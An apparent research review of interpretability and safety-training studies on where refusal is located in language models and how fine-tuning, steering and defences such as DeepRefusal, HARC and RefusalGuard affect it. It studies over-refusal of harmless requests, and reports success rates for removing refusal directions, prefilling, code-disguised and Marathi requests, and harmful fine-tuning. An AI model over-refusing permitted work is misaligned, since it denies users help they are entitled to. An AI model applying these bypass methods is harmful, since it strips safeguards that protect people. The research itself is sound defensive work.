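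In *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, the average difference was 0.08 standard deviations for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama. Researchers usually regard anything below 0.2 as negligible. The paper also tested the random perpendicular vectors alone, using ten for each trait, and these scored between 96 and 101 per cent of what the original vectors did. Its conference abstract gives the range as 95–100 per cent of the original efficacy.

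That is suspiciously high, because a random vector has no particular connection with formality and there is no obvious reason why it should make text as formal as a vector built for the purpose. High baseline scores may explain the result. Differences of up to 0.022 in formality amounted to less than 2.5 per cent, which implies that typical scores were around 0.9 out of 1. If efficacy is a ratio of such scores and the model's ordinary replies were already formal, a vector that did nothing would also reach nearly 100 per cent.

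The comparison between the original and altered vectors also has weaknesses. Adding a perpendicular component always makes a vector longer, and Venkatesh and Kurapath kept the component small enough that the length stayed about the same. A 5 per cent increase in length, for example, would limit the component to about a third of the original vector's length. They also expected the two vectors' scores to correlate strongly across prompts, but the correlations with ten random vectors were between 0.02 and 0.41.

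A vector perpendicular to $v$ is also not necessarily in the null space. In the example, $(0, 1, 0)$ is perpendicular to $v$ but changes the second output. Venkatesh and Kurapath did not estimate the null space, so they tested only a rough consequence of their theory. Other experiments show that random vectors are poor substitutes in the case of refusal, since removing a random direction has generally left refusals in place. It seems safe to accept that behaviour doesn't determine a unique vector, but Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiment can't show how different the equivalent vectors may be.

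### Getting back to one vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath list four conditions under which researchers could recover a unique vector, at least up to its length:

- **Independence.** The trait consists of statistically independent parts that combine linearly and do not follow a normal distribution. A standard technique, independent component analysis, can then separate them.
- **Sparsity.** The true vector has few non-zero entries. In the example, this picks out $(2, 0, 0)$.
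- **Several environments.** Researchers compare prompts, models or layers in which accidental correlations change but the trait's effect does not. The second prompt in the example does this by exposing $n$.
- **Consistency across layers.** The vectors for one trait at successive layers have a known relationship, which rules out candidates that fit only one layer.

These conditions come from existing theory, and Venkatesh and Kurapath leave thorough testing to future work. Each adds an assumption about how the model represents the trait. If the model really used $(3, 1, -1)$, a search for the sparsest vector would still return $(2, 0, 0)$, and the model's behaviour would not reveal the mistake.

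Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found some regularity among refusal vectors without making such assumptions. They used three methods to produce vectors for two small models. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, so by that measure they had little in common. Cheng and colleagues then traced each vector's effect through the rest of the model, looking for a circuit, meaning a set of connections between components that is enough to carry the effect.

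About a tenth of the connections recovered 85 per cent of the effect. The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by roughly 90 per cent or more, whereas random circuits of the same sizes would overlap by less than 15 per cent. A circuit found with one vector also worked for the others, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10 per cent of the effect. Vectors that look different may therefore act through largely the same connections, which makes the circuit a better candidate than any vector for where the conflict is located.

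Cheng and colleagues also set 85 to 96 per cent of a vector's entries to zero and kept most of its effect, and the methods agreed on some of the entries that mattered. This gives the sparsity condition some support, although a tenth of the connections is still about 900 in one model and 13,500 in another. The circuits also cover only the part of the model after the point of steering, and they show how the effect of steering passes through it. A model that refuses without steering might use a different circuit.

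### Refusals of different kinds

The direction associated with refusal varies with the kind of refusal, which suggests that refusal does not have a single location. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and requests that assume the model has a body. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to directions for questions that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities.

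Yet adding almost any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. The style of the refusal depended on the direction. The direction for requests that treat the model as human produced refusals saying that the model was not human, and the direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

Part of this similarity is a ceiling effect. At the strengths used for the main comparison, most directions made the models refuse more than 90 per cent of both harmful and harmless requests, which leaves little room for differences. But at least one direction, the one for incomplete questions in Qwen, kept refusal rates at their unsteered level of about 50 per cent.

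Removing the directions revealed larger differences. The table shows the percentage of previously refused requests that the models stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective single category | 0.9 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Most effective single category | 73.5 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Direction common to all categories | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

If a model can reach a refusal by several routes, adding a signal to any of them produces a refusal, but blocking a single route often fails to prevent one. In the same way, a lamp with two switches wired in parallel stays lit until both are off. The paper gives a similar explanation. Using sparse autoencoders, it finds a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, along with others specific to a few.

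The figures for removal are not entirely consistent. The paper also reports that removing a direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated them, while the models still refused 30 to 50 per cent of requests in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the 1.8 per cent it gives for the same direction in Gemma, unless the shared test contained mostly other kinds of refusal.

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found no small set of directions, layers or attention heads that carried refusal in the Qwen models tested, although a single direction carried it in one model from another family.

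### Refusing harm and refusing by mistake

Over-refusal is relevant to conflict between safety and helpfulness because a safety habit visibly makes the model less helpful. For example, a model may decline to translate a sentence because it mentions killing. If over-refusal and justified refusal had separate locations in the model's activations, developers could remove the first and keep the second.

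Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, looked for a separation between justified refusals and over-refusals in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model five tasks, including translation and sentiment analysis, with content ranging from harmless to harmful. The directions for justified refusals were similar across tasks, and a single direction captured about 80 per cent of the set. The directions for over-refusals were shorter and varied with the task. Their average had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for justified refusals.

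The model's activations on over-refused requests were close to its activations on requests for the same task that it had answered. For example, a wrongly refused translation request was closer to an answered translation request than to a refused harmful request. This fits the idea that the model first represents the task and then makes a small adjustment that leads it to refuse.

A probe could tell the two kinds of refusal apart almost perfectly, even in the first layer. Maskey and colleagues warn that the prompts came from different datasets and used different words, so the probe may have detected only their wording. Being able to decode a difference from a layer's activations therefore doesn't show that the model distinguishes the two kinds of refusal there.

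Interventions gave a more useful result. The table compares removing the general refusal direction with steering that depends on the task.

| | Over-refusal | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55% | 65% |
| General direction removed | 25% | 20% |
| Task-dependent steering | 0% | 30% |

Removing the general refusal direction eliminated more justified refusals than mistaken ones. Task-dependent steering kept more of the justified refusals and removed more of the mistaken ones, but the model still lost more than half of its justified refusals. These interventions separated the two kinds of refusal less well than the geometry of the activations would suggest.

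All 48 over-refusals in the main dataset came from translation and sentiment analysis, so the evidence that directions vary with the task comes mainly from two tasks, though Maskey and colleagues report a similar pattern in a larger set of 12 tasks. When they copied the output of single attention heads from answered prompts into refused ones, the most effective heads reversed only 3 of 49 over-refusals and none of 10 justified refusals. They conclude that many components contribute to a refusal.

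### Not knowing and not being willing

A model can also refuse because it doesn't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares this with refusing because an answer could cause harm, using 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In each set, one question asks about something the model can't know, one asks for something sensitive, and the other two are answerable versions of these. For example, the questions in a set might ask how to find the phone number of an invented person, a private individual or a public office. The matching removes most differences in topic and wording, which weaken the comparison between over-refusal and justified refusal.

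Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosines between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. The paper adds that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common direction halfway between them. This is the same finding in another form. If two unit vectors have cosine $c$, each has a component of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + c}{2}}$$

along the line halfway between them. With $c = 0.70$ this is 0.92, and even two perpendicular vectors would give 0.71. The cosine is the better guide, and it indicates a large overlap with a real difference.

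The overlap was also stronger in one direction. Probes trained on safety refusals classified 80 to 86 per cent of cases correctly when tested on knowledge refusals, but probes trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58 to 63 per cent on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50. The signal that marks a safety refusal therefore seems to be the more general one. A vector that makes a model less cautious about harm might therefore also make it less likely to admit ignorance, and counting harmful replies would not reveal this loss of honesty.

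The paper describes refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that a model first settles on refusing and only later, in its upper layers, on the reason. The directions separated most sharply in the upper layers, and the result held when the researchers measured it against other layers. But the lopsided transfer between probes was already present in early layers, so the models carried some information about the kind of refusal well before the end. The evidence for this order also comes mostly from decoding, and does not show that the model uses the common signal first.

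### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Researchers had already seen the difference between locating something in a model and controlling it when they tried to change facts stored in a model's weights. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to edit a fact is in the weights where it is stored. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly.

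The researchers used a method called causal tracing to locate a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the subject's name lowered this to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability came back. A restoration that raised the probability to 0.462 would recover half of the loss, which would suggest that those activations carry much of the information about the fact.

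They then edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a chosen false answer. If $p$ is the probability of that answer before the edit and $p^*$ its probability afterwards, the score for the edit is

$$\frac{p^* - p}{1 - p}.$$

Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.91, for instance, scores 0.9.

Finding a fact in a layer by tracing was a poor guide to whether editing that layer would work. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, in the layer that the editing method normally uses, and near zero in most other layers. Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in editing success each factor explained.

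| Used to predict editing success | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Where tracing found the fact | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

One reason for caution is that edits nearly always worked, with an average score above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with four editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage points, although much of the variation remained.

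The proposed explanation is that a change in one layer can override information that other layers have added to the residual stream. Many layers could store a given fact, and some do. Tracing may still correctly identify where activations carry the fact, but it doesn't show where an edit would work best, and a successful edit doesn't confirm where the fact was stored.

The study covers short factual sentences and two fairly small models, and refusal is a different kind of behaviour, but the same reasoning applies to steering. A vector that reliably makes a model refuse harmless requests may override the model's ordinary computation at a place that previously had little to do with refusal. Glass and colleagues saw a related effect in weights, when fine-tuned models began refusing again without regaining the component that an edit had removed.

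### How definite a place can be

Evidence supports some coarse claims about location. Reblitz-Richardson examined the point where the prompt ends and the reply begins in four models. The activations there varied in about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. In the three models where positions within the text were also measured, activations at those positions varied in more than 33. Refusal depends on the activations at the point where the reply begins, but so does any other choice about how to begin a reply, such as which language to use.

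Such a narrow channel also makes overlap between directions hard to interpret. In OLMo-3, directions that all represented moral content overlapped by 0.40 to 0.47 at this point, less than the 0.557 that random directions could reach. Since overlap didn't reveal this known relationship, a low overlap between refusal and something else can't show that the two are unrelated.

In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping harmful content out of the activations consistently lowered the refusal signal in earlier layers but had no consistent effect at the layer where Reblitz-Richardson read the decision. Earlier layers had apparently already determined whether the model would refuse. In OLMo-3, the same swap still lowered the refusal signal at the corresponding point. A finding about where refusal happens in one model may therefore not hold for another of similar size.

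A more precise location for the refusal signal would be a long list of components, because the signal is spread across many of them. In OLMo-3, the attention head that contributed most to the signal accounted for 11.7 per cent of the heads' measured contribution. The top ten accounted for 45 per cent, and it took 67 to reach 80 per cent. These figures exclude the feed-forward parts, which supplied 38 per cent of the signal.

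A conflict would be harder to locate than refusal because it involves two signals. Researchers would have to find activations that ordinarily push a model towards helping and others that push it towards refusing, then show that each weakens the other's effect on the reply. The closest evidence comes from the answer-format heads that Epifantsev and colleagues switched off in Llama, but following a format is a narrow kind of helpfulness, and the result did not hold in Qwen.

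So somebody who says that a conflict lies "in function" can be referring to a place only if they can name the components, the model and the kind of request, and show that the model uses those components without steering. Otherwise they are describing how behaviour changes under intervention. That description can still be precise, and it avoids the problem of equivalent vectors. In the example with three activations, the cosine between the two aims depended on the choice of vector, but the effects on the outputs were $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ in every case. Similarly, the steering that ended over-refusal in Maskey and colleagues' sample also cut refusals of harmful requests by 35 points. The intervention has that trade-off whether or not anyone finds where in the model it arises.

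## What weight measurements still predict, and what training can repair

Steering and adversarial inputs don't change a model's weights, but fine-tuning does, and developers often fine-tune a model after its safety training. Measurements of the weights can then help explain why training on harmless material makes a model less safe, which no experiment on a frozen model can do. Training can also make refusals harder to disrupt, even by methods that don't change the weights.

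### How harmless training can bend towards harm

Fine-tuning on mathematics problems or everyday instructions weakens refusals, even though a random change to a large model's weights should barely affect them. If a model has a billion weights and its refusals depend on 1,000 directions in the space of those weights, a random update would have, on average, only a millionth of its squared length along those directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakening to the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, which can turn an initially harmless update towards the directions that safety depends on.

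They identify those directions with the Fisher information matrix, $F$. It records how much a model's probabilities for its replies change when its weights move slightly in a given direction. If the model already gives ideal replies and $\Delta$ is a small change to its weights, the safety loss is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta.$$

"Safety loss" here means the fall in the average log-probability that the model gives to safe replies. The argument needs three conditions:

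1. Low-rank sensitivity: a few directions account for nearly all of $F$, so movement along them is costly and other movement is almost free.
2. Initial orthogonality: at the start of fine-tuning, the gradient has almost no component along the sensitive directions.
3. Curvature coupling: as the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions.

Let $g$ be the fine-tuning gradient at the start and $H$ the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After training for a short time $t$, the weights have moved by about

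$$-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g.$$

Because of initial orthogonality, the first term causes almost no drift along the sensitive directions. Through curvature coupling, the second term does cause drift along them, which grows as $t^2$. The safety loss depends on the square of this drift, so it grows as $t^4$.

A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, both starting at 0, shows this happening. Let the safety loss be $4y^2$, so that only $y$ is sensitive, and let the fine-tuning loss be $-x - xy$, which has the gradient $(-1-y,\ -x)$. At the start the gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so the first step changes only $x$. Once $x$ is above zero, training also raises $y$. After time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ about $t^2/2$, so the safety loss is about $t^4$. Doubling the training time makes the drift in $y$ about four times as large and the safety loss about 16 times as large, so the loss rises from about 0.0001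 at $t = 0.1$ to 0.0016 at $t = 0.2$. Halfway through such a run, the safety loss is only about 6 per cent of its final value, which could make a smooth decline in safety look like a sudden collapse.

At the start of this example, the gradient of the safety loss is zero, so its dot product with the fine-tuning gradient is also zero, and a test for gradient conflict would find none. At $t = 0.2$ the cosine between the two gradients is $-0.19$, and at $t = 1$ it is $-0.61$. Low overlap at the start therefore doesn't rule out conflict, and overlap that develops later can matter a good deal. This may be why Guo and colleagues found that even the training examples that conflicted least with safety did serious damage. It is also a reason to be cautious about scores computed before training, such as those Cai and colleagues gave to attention heads.

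Springer and colleagues argue that the same effect undermines defences that remove the sensitive part of each update, unless the developer keeps recalculating which directions are sensitive. The example suggests a narrower conclusion, because removing the $y$ part of every step would keep $y$ at zero however strong the coupling was. Such a defence fails if the sensitive directions change as the weights move, or if the developer checks for overlap only at the start.

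### How much of the theory the experiments test

The fourth-power law is less secure than the two-weight example suggests. The proof approximates the safety loss by a quadratic formula, with an error of up to some multiple of $t^3$. When $t$ is small, $t^3$ is bigger than $t^4$ (ten times bigger at $t = 0.1$), so the proof doesn't guarantee a fourth-power loss in early training, which is where the law is supposed to hold. The example avoids this problem only because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. A small but nonzero initial overlap also adds a loss that grows as $t^2$ and can dominate at first. If the sensitive directions rotate during training, the result holds only when the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

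The theory also assumes that the model starts with perfect safety behaviour and that training proceeds in infinitely small steps. An appendix replaces the first assumption with a weaker one about the shape of the safety loss near the starting point.

Springer and colleagues tested the first condition by estimating $F$ from 100 safe replies. In every part of the models they examined, sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. Some of this concentration was inevitable, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have sensitivity in at most 100 directions. The team did not measure curvature coupling, which takes too much computation for a large model, or track safety loss over time to see whether it followed the fourth power.

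They then fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets, either training all the weights or using LoRA. Another language model scored the replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
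| Everyday instructions, random | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Everyday instructions, selected to damage safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Answers to harmful requests | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Two of the Llama models trained with LoRA were no more harmful than the original, although the paper describes the loss of safety as unavoidable. Training on the same mathematics problems made one model much less safe but not another.

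To connect these results with the theory, the researchers computed an overlap score, $\Delta^\top F \Delta$, from each model's final weight change $\Delta$. When they trained all the weights, bad medical and financial advice scored about as high as openly harmful data, and the benign datasets scored much lower. The score therefore identified advice data that broke safety even though it contained no harmful requests. It did not clearly identify the selected everyday instructions, and the mathematics data made Qwen fairly harmful despite a low score. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm. The researchers suggest this is because LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original $F$ doesn't capture.

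The overlap score can only be calculated from the finished weight change, so it is better seen as a check after training than as the advance risk assessment the paper presents. A developer could run this check without sending the model any harmful prompts. The score also can't distinguish changes that weaken refusals from changes that strengthen them, since squaring removes the sign. The theory assumes a model that starts out perfect and can only get worse, so the sign doesn't matter there, but it does matter for real models, which start out imperfect.

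### What freezing weights can and cannot prevent

Finding a stable set of weights that refusal depends on is difficult, and freezing them during later fine-tuning wouldn't guarantee that the model kept refusing. In the two-signal model that refuses when $2h_1 - h_2$ is positive, someone could freeze the coefficients 2 and -1 and still train the earlier layers. If that training weakened the harm signal $h_1$ enough, the model would comply.

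Freezing every weight would prevent this, but it would also prevent fine-tuning. It would not stop steering or adversarial inputs, which worked on models whose weights were all fixed. The developer of an open-weight model also can't make anyone else keep the weights frozen.

A more promising approach is to change the weights beforehand, so that refusals survive when something disturbs the activations.

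### Training a model to refuse without its usual signal

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, trained models to keep refusing while software removed part of their refusal signal. The method, DeepRefusal, starts by finding a refusal direction $u$. During training, the software picks layers and token positions at random and changes the activation $h$ there to

$$h' = h - q\,(u \cdot h)\,u,$$

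where $q$ is 1 at the chosen places and 0 everywhere else. The training target for a harmful request is still a refusal, and for a harmless one it is still an ordinary answer. Since the model can't rely on the usual signal, the training rewards weights that produce refusals by other routes. In terms of the lamp with two switches in parallel, the training wires in extra switches.

Some of the training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply, and the model must then stop and refuse. This defends against prefilling, in which a user writes the start of the model's answer.

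The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that three models answered when the researchers removed a refusal direction, which they recalculated for each trained model. The middle column is for models that had the same training, including the harmful openings, but without the random removal.

| Model | Original | Trained without removal | Trained with removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.5 | 77.7 | 0.2 |
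| Llama 2 7B | 90.4 | 80.6 | 36.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 78.9 | 77.4 | 0.0 |

The middle column shows that the random removal made the difference, not additional safety training alone. Latent adversarial training, which had produced a model that resisted a simple input attack but not steering, also failed here. Llama 3 trained this way answered 91 per cent of the requests.

Llama 2 is the exception. Removing the original model's refusal direction had no effect on the trained model, but removing a newly calculated direction prevented more than a third of its refusals. At least in that model, the training seems to have partly moved the weakness instead of eliminating it. On Llama 3, the researchers also tried three other ways of constructing a refusal direction, and none made the model answer more than 1.3 per cent of requests.

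The protection extended to some inputs that the training hadn't included. Llama 3 answered 29 per cent of a set of harmful requests in Marathi before the training and under 1 per cent after it. Requests disguised as code succeeded 87 per cent of the time against the original Llama 3 and almost never against the trained one, but they succeeded 74 per cent of the time against a trained Mistral model. The training also needed the harmful openings to protect against prefilling. Llama 3 trained without them kept refusing when the direction was missing, but prefilling succeeded 84 per cent of the time.

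This robustness had a drawback that varied with how often the software removed the signal. The software makes one random choice for each layer and another for each position, and it removes the signal only where both choices select removal. The first column below shows the resulting share of layer and position combinations where the signal is removed. The figures come from a separate set of runs on Llama 3, so the figure for 25 per cent differs slightly from the main result.

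| Places where the signal is removed in training | Harmful requests answered after removal | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 1% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 9% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 25% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 49% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Most of the gain came between 9 and 25 per cent, where refusals of harmless requests rose by only 5 points. Above 25 per cent, the model refused harmless requests much more often but became barely any safer. Xie and colleagues say that their method doesn't raise over-refusal significantly, but they give no figure for the original models, so we can't tell how much of the over-refusal the training caused.

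Llama 3's general knowledge score stayed at about 64 per cent, and its mathematics score fell from 75 to 72 per cent. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, fell from 6.9 to 5.9. The same training without the removal lowered the MT-Bench score to 6.3, so ordinary refusal training accounts for more than half of that drop.

The failure is visible in the activations, but the repair is a change to the weights. Training can therefore still be a remedy when a refusal collapses because one component is missing. A successful repair doesn't prove that particular weights were at fault, because a backup can preserve the refusal whatever caused the first component to fail.

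### Linking the recognition of harm to refusal

Chua and colleagues designed their training method, HARC, for cases in which a model recognises a harmful request but doesn't refuse it. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between an activation and the harmfulness direction at the end of the request, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine with the refusal direction at the end of the whole prompt. For a harmful prompt, the method adds the penalty

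$$\max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $m$ is the level that both signals should reach. With $m = 0.5$, a prompt that gives the model a persona might have $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.6$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$. The harmfulness signal is already high enough and adds nothing, but the weak refusal signal adds 0.4. For a harmless prompt, the penalty is for any positive signal. A second pair of penalties does the same during the reply, to catch requests whose harm the model recognises only once it has started to write.

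The training rewards the model when both signals are high on the same prompts. No term in the penalty directly makes one signal depend on the other, so both could be high without any causal link between them. After training, the two directions were more alike in the layers concerned, so some connection did form.

HARC also trains the model on examples of refusals and penalises it for drifting from its original answers to harmless prompts. The table compares HARC with training on the refusal examples alone. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the first column gives the average harmfulness of replies under four kinds of prompt attack.

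| Model | Harmfulness under attack | Safe requests refused | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal examples | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HARC | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, refusal examples | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HARC | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.72 |

Training on refusals alone made the models safer but less helpful, as one would expect if the two objectives conflicted. HARC improved safety, reduced mistaken refusals on this test and left ordinary performance about the same. The original models could therefore be made safer without becoming less helpful, at least as these tests measure safety and helpfulness.

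The linked signals account for only part of the improvement. In Llama, adding the penalty for drifting from the original answers cut refusals of safe requests from 0.24 to 0.07 without any linking. Linking the signals then roughly halved the remaining harmfulness. Linking them at both points worked no better against attacks, on average, than linking them only before the reply, but it produced the fewest mistaken refusals.

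The results on larger models are more mixed. HARC lowered the harmfulness score of Llama 3.1 70B from 0.62 to 0.06 and that of Qwen2.5 72B from 0.52 to 0.15. But on a second over-refusal test, the proportion of safe requests refused rose from 0.02 to 0.07 for Llama and from 0.03 to 0.15 for Qwen.

Requests disguised as code remained the hardest to stop, with the harmfulness score in Llama 3.1 8B falling only from 0.35 to 0.29. These requests raise neither signal before the reply, so the training has little to strengthen. Chua and colleagues did not test whether HARC withstands steering, but they found that it does not withstand harmful fine-tuning. After about 160 harmful examples, Llama 3.1 8B was as unsafe as before HARC, which they attribute to how narrow the original change was.

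### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, try to prevent fine-tuning from damaging refusals in the first place. They freeze the original model and train small added modules that edit its activations, so the method is a kind of steering with trained weights of its own. Before training, they find a set of directions that control refusal. If $\delta$ is an edit and $P$ keeps only the part of it that lies along those directions, the training minimises

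$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert P\delta \rVert^2,$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the new task and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If refusal depends only on the first entry of an activation, for example, the edit $(3, 4)$ incurs a penalty of $9\lambda$ for the 3 and none for the 4. The modules are free to learn the task in any way that leaves refusal alone.

Without the penalty, the changes the task called for interfered more and more with refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the part of the change along the refusal directions was 12 per cent as long as the whole change at the start and 46 per cent after 1,000 steps. Springer and colleagues predict this pattern of a small initial overlap that grows for weights, although here it appears in activations. Harmful compliance rose from 7 per cent to 17 per cent after 200 steps, 23 per cent after 400 and 41 per cent after 1,000,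 which looks nothing like a fourth power. However, the theorem describes a loss rather than compliance, and it covers only the earliest part of training.

With the penalty, interference reached only 20 per cent and harmful compliance only 12 per cent. The penalty applies directly to edits along the refusal directions, so it was likely to keep interference low. The lower harmful compliance is better evidence that protecting those directions preserves refusal.

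RefusalGuard also preserved refusals much better than ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama 3.1 8B answered 71 per cent of the requests in one harmful set with LoRA and under 1 per cent with RefusalGuard. After training on harmless medical questions, it answered 35 per cent with LoRA and 4 per cent with RefusalGuard. Accuracy on the medical questions was 79.2 per cent with LoRA and 77.5 per cent with RefusalGuard. The protection works only if whoever does the fine-tuning cooperates, since someone who wanted a harmful model would leave out the penalty.

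LoRA and RefusalGuard differ in more than the penalty, so comparing different penalty strengths gives better evidence about the conflict between refusal and the new task than comparing the two methods. Asif and Amiri report this comparison for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Harmful compliance | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 78.1% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 77.9% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 77.6% |
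| 0.10 | 12% | 77.2% |
| 0.20 | 9% | 76.4% |
| 0.50 | 7% | 74.9% |

Reducing harmful compliance from 41 to 12 per cent lowered task performance by 0.9 points. Reducing it further to 7 per cent, its level before fine-tuning, lowered performance by another 2.3 points. Most of the damage to refusal was therefore unnecessary for learning the task, but repairing the rest reduced performance more.
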